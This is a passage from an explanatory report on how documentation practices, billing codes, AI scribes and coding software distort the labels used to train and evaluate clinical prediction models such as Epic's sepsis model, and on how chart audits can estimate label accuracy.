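Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It argued in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) that the researchers chose a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. It couldn't have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended.

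The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who didn't get antibiotics in time. Epic's strongest point was that the model would likely have identified these patients, who "otherwise might have been missed", if the hospital had used it in real time (TechTarget, *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*). A warning could have made a real difference to them, but at an alert rate of 18%, staff would have had to respond to about 6,900 flagged stays, or 38 for each of these patients.

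A low AUROC matters much less if a sepsis model saves lives. After Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson cited published work in which the company's model reduced the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

However, Dutta and colleagues note that the study behind the 44% figure compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the alert, and used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. An alert can lead staff to recognize and code milder cases, which lowers the death rate among coded patients even if nobody's outcome changes. Suppose a hospital used to code 100 patients with sepsis, of whom 20 died. With the alert, it also codes 50 patients with milder sepsis, of whom two die. Even if the alert saved nobody,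 the death rate would fall from 20% to about 15%, and the odds of death would fall by 31%.

The study can't separate better care from broader coding, so the alert may still have had a benefit. Time to antibiotics is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the bill in the same way, but the evidence on it is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement.

### A clinical definition for version 2

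Epic released a new version in 2022, trained on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. The company says that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist" when it developed its first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, after Epic's training data ended but about two years before it released version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied the definition in two parts:

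- **Suspected infection.** Clinicians order a culture of blood or another body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order.
- **Organ dysfunction.** A standard score of how badly the organs are failing rises by at least two points, between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

The researchers compared both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and it did better at every site. They also repeated the test using only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture:

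| Health system | Version 2, before sepsis criteria | Version 2, before clinicians' orders as well |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 |

These drops are small compared with version 1's in the earlier Michigan research. They are the best evidence that version 2 does more than repeat what clinicians already suspect, at least for patients they eventually treat.

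The figures still overstate the model's performance in some ways. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, up from 7% to 14% with version 1.

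Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

### One model, three right answers

Sepsis-3 is one of several sepsis definitions that a computer can apply to a record. Dutta and colleagues trained a copy of version 2 on Sepsis-3, using patients from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They then tested the same copy against three of the definitions on 198,494 encounters there. It ran silently, so no clinician saw its scores.

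| Definition | Main use | When sepsis starts | Median hours after arrival | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | First qualifying culture or antibiotic | 4.1 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reports | Signs of inflammation plus organ dysfunction | 5.8 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | First qualifying culture, antibiotic or organ dysfunction | 1.7 | 3,881 | 0.85 |

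With the same model, hospitals and scores, the AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on which definition of sepsis was used for evaluation. It was highest for SEP-1, even though the model was trained on Sepsis-3. SEP-1 may select patients who are easier to recognize, since it counted the fewest cases and 21.9% of them died in the hospital. The AUROC was also higher the later a definition put the start of sepsis, perhaps because the model then had more data. Three definitions are too few to test either explanation.

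An AUROC for sepsis therefore means little unless the definition of sepsis is stated. Epic's AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 and 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 were based on different definitions of sepsis, so the difference between those ranges doesn't measure improvement.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that performance didn't fall significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis. For Sepsis-3, this is partly because they set the start of sepsis at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic order and didn't count later scores, so a cutoff at those same orders could remove little more. A cutoff at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. It also raised a measure of precision, which suggests the mix of patients had changed, so the two AUROCs may not be comparable.

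### How much of the gain came from the label?

When Epic replaced the billing label with a clinical one in version 2, it also made several other changes, any of which could have raised the AUROC. Version 1 used one fixed set of weights for every hospital. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. The inputs changed as well.

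The test also favored version 2, because Wong and colleagues scored both versions against Sepsis-3, which only version 2 was trained to predict. The gap might have been smaller against billed sepsis. Part of the gain may therefore come from matching the training label to the test label, though that wouldn't make billed sepsis the better target.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area and found an AUROC of 0.86 against Sepsis-3. This is within the range that Wong and colleagues found with local training, so local training probably doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the patients and methods differed, and only a test with and without local training at the same hospital could measure its effect.

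Tuttle and colleagues also found that the result depended heavily on how they counted predictions. The 0.86 came from taking one score per stay, which was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. When they kept the same model and label but tested, hour by hour, whether a recent high score meant sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six under the first method.

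To isolate the label's effect, a developer would have to train the same kind of model twice on the same patients and inputs, once with billed sepsis as the label and once with Sepsis-3. The developer would then have to test both models against a third standard, such as physicians' reading of the charts. None of these evaluations did this. It's reasonable to think the new label helped, because billing codes were a poor source for onset time, but nobody has shown how much.

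### A clinical definition that still needs a doctor's suspicion

Sepsis-3 also depends on what clinicians do. A patient whose infection nobody suspects gets no culture or antibiotics, so doesn't count as a case however ill they become. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation left out sepsis that was never treated. The high AUROCs therefore don't measure how well version 2 finds these patients, whom a warning could help most.

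The definition can also produce false positives. For example, a doctor may order a culture and several doses of antibiotics for a patient with heart failure in case there is also an infection. If the heart failure damages the kidneys, the patient can meet both parts of the definition without having an infection. Dutta and colleagues note that Sepsis-3's infection criteria generally find more true infections than the Adult Sepsis Event's, but also include more patients without an infection.

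Training a model on one hospital's records may tie it more closely to the habits of that hospital's clinicians. If doctors at one hospital order cultures for almost every fever and doctors at another wait for clearer signs, each hospital's model will learn the local threshold for ordering cultures. The model will score well for this when tested at the same hospital, because the test labels depend on the same threshold.

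The model's alerts can also change the labels. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys, that patient may meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct whether or not there was an infection. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility because version 2 was already in use during their evaluation. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, and the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts, so any added effect was probably small. The Massachusetts and Boston-area evaluations avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

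Even with these faults, Sepsis-3 is a better training label than billing codes. Cultures and antibiotics are timestamped, and the organ measurements come largely from tests rather than a coder's choice.

### Predicting death from codes written afterwards

Some published models can make predictions without learning clinicians' habits, because their inputs include the conclusions that staff recorded at the end of the stay. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (December 2025), Ramadan, Liu and colleagues looked for this label leakage in 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, the public Boston database, starting with those that had the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs.

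Hospital coders finalize these codes after discharge, as MIMIC's documentation explains, so a model in real use wouldn't have them. To show how much the codes reveal, the researchers trained three kinds of model to predict death in the hospital from the codes alone. The AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record.

The codes that raised the predicted risk most included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A model that uses a brain death code to predict death has the outcome itself as an input. Other codes seem to have been linked to death less directly. A code for a minor scratch on the eye was among the most important inputs to one model, and the researchers suggest that staff have time to document such things only when a patient is fairly stable.

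The label in this experiment was accurate because the hospital knew which patients had died. The artifact was in the timing of the inputs, and it was also present in the test patients' records.

Using codes is partly defensible because doctors know about a patient's diabetes or broken leg soon after admission, so including the code gives away little even though it comes later. But MIMIC doesn't record when staff learned of each diagnosis. Many US hospital bills mark conditions that were "present on admission," but this doesn't solve the problem because coders add the marker after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only data that the hospital's software had stored by the time of the prediction. Codes from earlier stays can also be safe if nobody has edited them since.

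The 40.2% applies to frequently cited research on one database, not to models that hospitals use. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in research on private data, which outsiders can't check, but they have no evidence for this.

### Looking over the doctor's shoulder

A model can do well by following what clinicians do, even when its inputs are available in time. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well this could work using data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. They trained models on demographics, information available at admission and first-day charges. The charges show what clinicians ordered, such as a scan or a drug, but not what the scan found.

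These models had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in the hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. These scores were close to those of published models that used the full electronic record. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model helps clinicians only if it offers something new, instead of learning the next step they are likely to take.

Their result shows that a high AUROC isn't evidence that a model has found anything the clinicians missed in the measurements. It doesn't prove that full-record models rely on clinicians' orders, because two models can reach the same accuracy using different information. Charges also contain facts about the patient. For example, a charge for a ventilator means that someone judged the patient unable to breathe alone.

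Clinicians' suspicions can still be useful inputs, as Agniel and colleagues argued about the timing of blood tests. A hospital manager deciding how many intensive care beds to staff tomorrow hasn't examined the patients, so he or she could learn a great deal from a model that summarizes the doctors' orders.

The same prediction is much less useful to the doctor who placed the orders, so whether learning from clinicians is a fault depends on who uses the prediction and what they already know. The intended users of Epic's version 1 were largely the clinicians whose actions had supplied the labels, and at Michigan it couldn't identify patients with sepsis before those clinicians suspected it.

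## Notes and codes drafted by AI, from 2023

Sepsis labels depend on what clinicians do and write, and since 2023 software has been doing more of the writing. *AI scribes* listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. Other software reads the record afterwards and suggests billing codes. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit US hospital organizations, in which 60% were testing or using scribes and 45% were testing or using software that assigns codes by itself.

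### From a conversation to a code

GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by the office that audits federal programs for Congress, describes how the tools work. Combined with the account by Wennberg and colleagues, the sequence is:

1. The scribe records the conversation between the patient and the clinician.
2. A language model turns the conversation into a written summary of the visit.
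3. The clinician reviews the draft, corrects it and signs it.
4. Coding software scans the signed note together with laboratory results, the list of current problems and other notes. It proposes diagnoses, including ones that would move a hospital stay into a better-paid group.
5. A human coder accepts or rejects the proposals. The newest products can skip this step and assign the codes themselves.

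Suppose a woman's hemoglobin is slightly low the morning after she gives birth. She feels well and nobody treats it. A human coder would probably find no mention of anemia in the notes and assign no code, but software that checks laboratory results can propose an anemia code from that result alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), an insurers' association considers such diagnoses "particularly well-suited for detection by AI tools".

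AI-drafted codes could improve some labels. The diagnosis codes in Toronto and Palo Alto missed most of the abnormalities that blood tests showed, and software that reads every result would catch far more. But coders are supposed to leave out secondary diagnoses that didn't affect the patient's care. If the software applies this rule less strictly than human coders did, a code for anemia stops meaning "anemia that staff acted on" and comes closer to meaning "low hemoglobin on a test". A developer could reasonably want either label, but wouldn't want a dataset that mixes them.

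### Errors that enter with the draft

Some errors in AI-drafted notes begin with a misheard word. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the software transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". A clinician would probably catch both. If the second error stayed in the note, a program that searches for heart drugs would miss the prescription, and one that searches for depression might count the patient as depressed.

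A scribe can also put a fact in the wrong part of the note. After a patient at the same clinic described their cancer history, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", though the cardiologist had given no such advice. Such errors can make the doctor appear to be managing a condition that the patient only mentioned, and coding software may then add a diagnosis.

AI scribes sometimes record events that didn't happen. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that two of three commercial scribes documented a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. The software had rewritten what the patient said as the clinician's findings. The pre-filled templates described earlier also recorded examinations that nobody performed, but a template inserts the same wording every time, so a developer can search for it. An examination that a scribe invents from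 the patient's own words is harder to spot because it fits the rest of the visit.

Information may be missing from an AI-drafted note because the software dropped something that was said or because the clinician never said it aloud. If a doctor looks at a rash in silence, the scribe has nothing to record. In both cases, a label taken from the note would mark the finding as absent.

The error can also depend on the patient's language. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, and found that one product carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words reached the note far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). A scribe therefore can't be counted on to remove this systematic error, but the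 study doesn't show that the scribes made it worse, because a doctor who relies on the same interpreter might write down the same mistakes.

A note's wording can change its label even when the note is correct. Suppose half of a clinic's doctors write "T2DM" and half write "type 2 diabetes", and a developer's rule searches for "T2DM". If an AI scribe writes "type 2 diabetes" for everyone, the rule stops finding cases. Uniform wording would also cause false positives in programs that detect copied text by looking for repeated phrases, because a scribe may produce the same sentence at two visits without copying anything.

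### How often the drafts are wrong

In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences drafted by one AI scribe. They found an omission rate of 3.45% and a rate of 1.47% for hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the visit. If each note had 20 sentences, and each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, about a quarter of notes would contain at least one.

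Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes. The consultations came from British general practice, US outpatient care and written scenarios. An automated search proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to examine. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained, or slightly more than one per note. A physician on the team checked 21 of the remaining errors and agreed with 20, and an outside clinician checked 12 and agreed with all of them. The clinicians checked too few errors to give a precise estimate of the method's accuracy. The lead author works at the company Composo.

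In one consultation, the clinician explicitly took back a treatment, but two products recorded it as given. Existing error categories didn't cover this mistake. A "received treatment" label based on either record would be positive for a patient who never got the treatment.

Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the one earlier audit that counted the same way. But omissions made up only 23.1% of their errors, compared with 54% to 86% in audits by people. Their method probably explains some of this gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which comes from the same project, found that AI judges did little better than chance at noticing omissions. Omissions are harder to notice than invented sentences because they leave no text in the note for the judge to compare with the transcript.

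Clinicians reviewing an AI-drafted note can delete a wrong sentence when they see it, but to notice a missing one they have to remember the visit. Signed notes should therefore contain fewer errors than drafts, and a larger share of those errors should be omissions. Training labels taken from signed notes would then have more false negatives than false positives.

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that none of the six products it tested was consistently free of errors, and that all six left something out at least once. GAO says that few independent studies have tested these tools. It also says that some of the tools don't store the recording or transcript, so nobody can later check whether the note matched the visit.

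### More billing per visit

Scribes appear to change billing as well as notes. The University of California, San Francisco compared 698 of its physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, across nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. Adopters billed 1.81 more *relative value units* per week, a rise of 5.8%. These units measure the work and expense a service involves, and Medicare uses them to set its payments. The increase was worth about $3,044 a year per physician.

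Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, a rise of 2.8%. The extra visits therefore account for about half of the increase, and billing roughly 3% more per visit accounts for the rest. The doctors may have done more at each visit or coded the same work at a higher level. A. Jay Holmgren, the lead author, says which of these happened is still an open question.

Insurers denied the same share of claims from physicians who used a scribe as from those who did not. This shows that the notes met insurers' requirements, but an insurer can pay a claim without confirming that the patient had the diagnosis. UCSF runs the health system it studied and gains from higher billing. The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

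Larger figures come from vendors. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), based on a workshop with health systems, insurers, technology companies, investors and federal agencies, mentions a multihospital system whose revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician per month after it installed a scribe. That is about $12,000 a year, four times UCSF's figure. The figure comes from a report that Suki distributes on the benefits of its own scribe.

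The Peterson institute concluded that AI is raising billing intensity and medical spending. Insurers at the workshop said coding intensity rose as soon as hospitals switched the tools on. But the institute acknowledged that claims data lag too far behind to show the full effect, and its director, Caroline Pearson, told Axios that there wasn't yet good data for 2025 (*AI's unintended consequences*, 2026). GAO calls the overall effect on spending uncertain.

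### The dispute over $942 million

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association tried to estimate the cost of the change in hospitals. The association represents 31 insurance companies, which cover over 100 million people and would save money on hospital bills if they could reject some of the added diagnoses.

The association estimated that more intense coding of hospital stays cost its members an extra $942 million in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 coding. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that $653 million of this came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, codes for partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anemia diagnoses also increased, but blood transfusions didn't.

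The association's executives take this as evidence that software is finding more billable conditions in patients who are no sicker, but they don't attribute all of the increase to AI. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, told Muoio (2026) that "there may be an element of correct coding there", though she thinks upcoding is more likely (*Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

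The association's earlier brief, by Wennberg and colleagues, gives more detail on one diagnosis, anemia from blood loss after childbirth. The researchers separated hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this code had risen by more than 30% from the rest:

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-rising hospitals, anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
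| Fast-rising hospitals, transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals, anemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals, transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusion rates grew by half at the hospitals where anemia coding rose fastest, although the brief calls them flat. Anemia codes tripled there, from a starting rate about half that of the other hospitals. If the other hospitals were coding correctly and had similar patients, the increase from 4.0% to 7.9%, nearly half of the total rise, would be catching up and the rest would be excess. However, the researchers picked these hospitals because their coding rates rose, so a low starting point was likely and may have been partly chance.

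An audit provides stronger evidence of false codes. At one hospital system, the share of maternity stays coded with this anemia rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. A local Blue Cross plan reviewed maternity cases there with an obstetrician, and fewer than 20% met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. As a label for anemia, the code would have had a PPV below 20%. This figure can't be generalized to other hospitals, because the plan chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, did the review itself and didn't publish the number of cases.

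Neither analysis compares hospitals with and without AI tools. The evidence for AI's role is the timing of the increase, its concentration in certain hospitals and diagnoses, and vendors' marketing. Hospitals can also raise coding intensity in other ways, such as hiring more coders.

The American Hospital Association, whose members receive the payments, still argues that hospital patients are older and sicker. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to sicker patients. It also points out that some of the insurers complaining about hospitals' coding say their own members are sicker when that raises payments to the insurers. After the September estimate, the association said the analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess the tools' effects.

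An aging population can't easily explain why anemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals in under three years and barely changed at others, though it could explain a gradual nationwide rise in complex stays. Hospitals have a stronger objection to the comparison with transfusions. *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective*, in RACmonitor, a publication for hospital billing staff, argues that the insurers misunderstood the rules for reporting secondary diagnoses. A patient can properly have the anemia code without receiving blood if staff monitor the anemia with repeat blood tests.

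Vendors make the related argument that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The economist Christopher Whaley partly agrees. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but some "clinically just don't really matter" and still raise the payment.

### Why claims can't settle it

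An insurance claim lists diagnoses and billed services. It doesn't include the laboratory value behind the diagnosis or the doctor's reasoning. Suppose three women give birth at a hospital that has just installed coding software, and none of them needs a transfusion:

| What the chart contains | Code before the software | Code after | Effect on an anemia label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly low hemoglobin, iron tablets and repeat tests | None | Anemia | Corrects a false negative |
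| One slightly low hemoglobin, no action | None | Anemia | Depends on the target |
| Hemoglobin above the cutoff for anemia | None | Anemia | Adds a false positive |

An analyst who only counts anemia codes and transfusions, even across a thousand claims, can't tell whether the hospital corrected its undercoding, inflated its bills or did both. Telling these apart requires the patients' charts and laboratory results, which the insurers' September analysis of claims didn't use.

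Outpatient claims have the same weakness. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from Trilliant Health, studied six health systems that had announced using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. Trilliant Health considers better documentation the likely reason, while insurers looking at similar increases suspect inflated coding.

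The data can't show which explanation is right, because there was no comparison group, much of the period came before scribes were common, and the rules for choosing a visit level changed in 2021. The change also varied by illness. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits that were high-level rose from 45.4% to 57.8% for respiratory diseases, stayed at 39% for ear diseases and fell for eye diseases.

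### A rise in disease that never happened

New software, like a new payment rule, can shift labels, so the same patient may get a different label depending on whether the visit came before or after the change.

Suppose a health system treats 10,000 similar patients each year, and 1,000 of them have a certain disease. These invented counts show its codes in the year before it installed a scribe and coding software, and in the year after:

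| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases coded | 500 | 800 |
| Patients coded by mistake | 50 | 200 |
| Total coded | 550 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| PPV | 91% | 80% |

A model trained on both years, with the date as an input, would learn a risk of 5.5% for the first year and 10% for the second. Someone reading its predictions would conclude that the disease had become almost twice as common, although the same number of patients had it in both years.

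The second year's total happens to be right, since 1,000 patients have the disease and 1,000 have the code. But 200 of the codes belong to patients without the disease, and 200 real cases have no code. A developer who checked only the total against a reliable survey would find no error in the new labels.

Removing the date from the inputs might not help. If the model reads notes, it can probably recognize a scribe's style, and the style indicates which coding habits apply. Both kinds of label can also occur in the same period. At UCSF, fewer than half of the physicians studied had adopted a scribe, so two similar patients seen in the same week could have had their notes written differently.

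As with the two wards in the pain example, a model could then raise its AUROC by recognizing which doctors used a scribe, without getting better at finding the disease. A health system that offered extra care to the patients with the highest scores would favor those doctors' patients.

A model trained before the software was introduced, when 5.5% of patients received codes, would appear to underestimate the risk in the second year. The usual remedy is to adjust its predictions until they match recent data, but here that would fit them to the new coding habits. If the model also uses past diagnoses as inputs, a patient whose chart gains three old conditions may get a higher score without being any sicker.

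### Models that predict the next entry

Some newer models, called *generative models of health records*, learn to predict the next entry in a patient's record from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. They don't have a label for a particular disease. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, the developer can have the model generate many possible futures for that patient and count how often the event appears. If 10 of 100 simulated futures contain an anemia code, the model's estimate is 10%.

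The 10% is the chance that an anemia code will appear in the patient's record. The model is trained to predict the record itself, so a billing code that nobody can support counts as a correct answer just as a real broken leg does. That target is appropriate if a hospital wants to forecast its paperwork, but it is misspecified if a doctor reads the 10% as the patient's chance of getting anemia.

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi-2M, a well-known medical model trained on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project that links volunteers' health data. The model predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, with accuracy similar to that of models built for single diseases. It was less accurate when the team tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark.

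Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned biases from its data sources. UK Biobank combines hospital records, general practitioners' records and volunteers' own reports, but not every participant has all three. A diagnosis from hospital records raised the model's predicted risk of other conditions that mostly hospitals record, such as sepsis. Part of that link is medical, since people who go to hospital are sicker, but part reflects which records UK Biobank held. Volunteers also had to be alive to join, so the data include illnesses but no deaths from before they joined.

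Epic, the health records company whose sepsis model learned from hospital bills, has built much larger models from Cosmos, its collection of patient records from many US health systems. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler et al., 2025) describes models trained on 115 billion recorded events from 118 million patients. On 78 tasks, they generally matched or beat models trained specifically for each task, and the larger ones did better.

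The tests compared the models' predictions with later entries in the same kind of record. Documentation habits that staff repeat reliably are easy to predict, so a larger model may get better at predicting these artifacts as well as disease. Improvement with scale therefore doesn't show that the artifacts cancel out. If hospitals in such a collection install coding software at different times, the model may also learn to simulate different amounts of illness for similar patients.

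### Training on text that AI wrote

As AI scribes spread, more of the notes available for training will be AI drafts edited by clinicians. The main experiment on how training on AI-written text can affect a model comes from outside medicine. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on ordinary text, used its output to train a second model, and repeated this for several generations. The output got worse, and unusual content tended to disappear first. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

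In medical notes, the unusual content would include rare diseases and odd symptoms, and a busy clinician might not notice if a draft left them out. But notes drafted by AI scribes differ from the text in that experiment because each draft starts from a new conversation with a patient, and a clinician can correct it. New information therefore keeps entering the record.

Shmatko and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained a second model entirely on patient histories generated by their first, Delphi-2M. The second model was only slightly less accurate than the original. But they tested it against real records, so it would also have scored well for reproducing the artifacts in those records. The generated histories were also lists of coded diagnoses, which have no equivalent of a sentence that a scribe left out.

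## How a label can be audited, from re-reading charts to rebuilding the label

An ordinary accuracy test can't expose documentation artifacts, so auditors have to check the labels directly. They started by rereading charts and have since added laboratory data, software logs and statistical methods, which take less reading but miss other kinds of error.

### Reading charts on both sides of the label

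Suppose a developer has records of 100,000 hospital stays, 5,000 of them labeled as pneumonia. An auditor randomly picks 200 of the positives and 400 of the negatives and mixes them together. Clinicians who don't know the labels then read each full chart and judge whether the patient had pneumonia.

| | Labeled positive | Labeled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Charts read | 200 | 400 |
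| True cases found | 150 (75%) | 8 (2%) |
| Estimated true cases among all such stays | 3,750 | 1,900 |

The label's PPV is 75%. Its sensitivity is 3,750 / (3,750 + 1,900), or about 66%.

The label's sensitivity can't be calculated directly from the sample, where it identified 150 of the 158 cases (95%), because the auditor read one in 25 of the positives but only about one in 238 of the negatives. Each missed case in the sample therefore represents about 238 missed cases, while each identified case represents only 25.

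An auditor who reads only positives, as in the UCLA hernia study, can't estimate sensitivity. In this example the PPV would be 75% whether 0.2% or 10% of the negatives were really cases, but the sensitivity would be 95% in the first situation and 28% in the second. A hospital could raise its PPV by coding only the obvious cases, though it would then miss more of the others.

The 66% is a rough estimate because it depends on eight charts. With eight missed cases in 400 negative charts, the true share could plausibly be from 0.9% to 3.9%, which puts the sensitivity between about 50% and 82%. Halving that range would take about four times as many negative charts. The auditor can save some reading by sampling more heavily from negatives with a sign of the disease, such as antibiotics and a chest X-ray, and then weighting each group by its size. Reading only those charts would miss the patients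 nobody suspected of having pneumonia.

An overall figure can also hide differences between hospitals. Suppose the 100,000 stays came from two hospitals, and the auditor read enough charts at each to get these estimates:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Labeled positive | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| True cases among them | 2,550 | 1,200 |
| Missed cases | 300 | 1,600 |
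| PPV | 85% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 43% |

The totals are the same as before. Pneumonia is almost equally common at the two hospitals, with 2,850 and 2,800 cases, but the label makes it look 50% more common at hospital A. The label can distort comparisons between patient groups in the same way, for instance if staff investigate less thoroughly when a patient needs an interpreter.

To estimate a separate rate for each hospital, the auditor needs a large enough sample from each one. If the 400 negative charts were spread evenly over ten hospitals, each would get 40. Even if 2% of the negative charts at every hospital were missed cases, nearly half of the hospitals would show none in their samples.

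Readers also disagree with each other. Auditors often have two people read the same charts, then report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far the readers' agreement exceeds chance. If two readers each marked 5% of charts positive at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only (95 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Re-reading charts is slow. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier review in which four trained reviewers took six months to check a short list of variables for 100 of the study's 1,000 patients. Checking a single yes-or-no question would take less time per chart, but a clinician would still have to open every chart.

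Careful reading also can't correct errors in the chart. A reviewer who finds "ears normal" in a template will probably accept it, and a patient whose pneumonia nobody noticed may look healthy to the reviewer too.

### Evidence from outside the note

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by using evidence that staff produced for another purpose. Laboratory values are the most useful, because a program can apply one cutoff to every patient with almost no work. The comparison of codes with blood tests in Toronto and Palo Alto used this method. It covers only patients who had the test, and doctors order tests for patients they are worried about.

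Treatments are weaker evidence. Years of insulin prescriptions support a diabetes code, but three days of antibiotics show only that someone suspected an infection.

Death records are reliable on whether and when a patient died, but less reliable on the cause. They can help interpret a change in coding. If the number of patients coded with pneumonia doubles and the number of deaths among them stays the same, the added patients probably had milder pneumonia or none.

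Combining several kinds of evidence can also improve a label's timing. In *Development and validation of an algorithm to identify severe sepsis onset*, Homayouni, Morrell and colleagues (2026) used notes and structured data to build a timeline of each patient's signs of inflammation, organ dysfunction and documented infection. They compared the algorithm's results with manual reviews of 2,030 sepsis cases at a Michigan health system. On average, the algorithm dated the first documentation of infection 20 minutes earlier than the reviewers did.

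An average difference of 20 minutes doesn't show who was right. There could also be large disagreements about individual patients, since early and late differences cancel out in the average. All 2,030 patients had sepsis, so the comparison can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

### Sudden changes in a label's frequency

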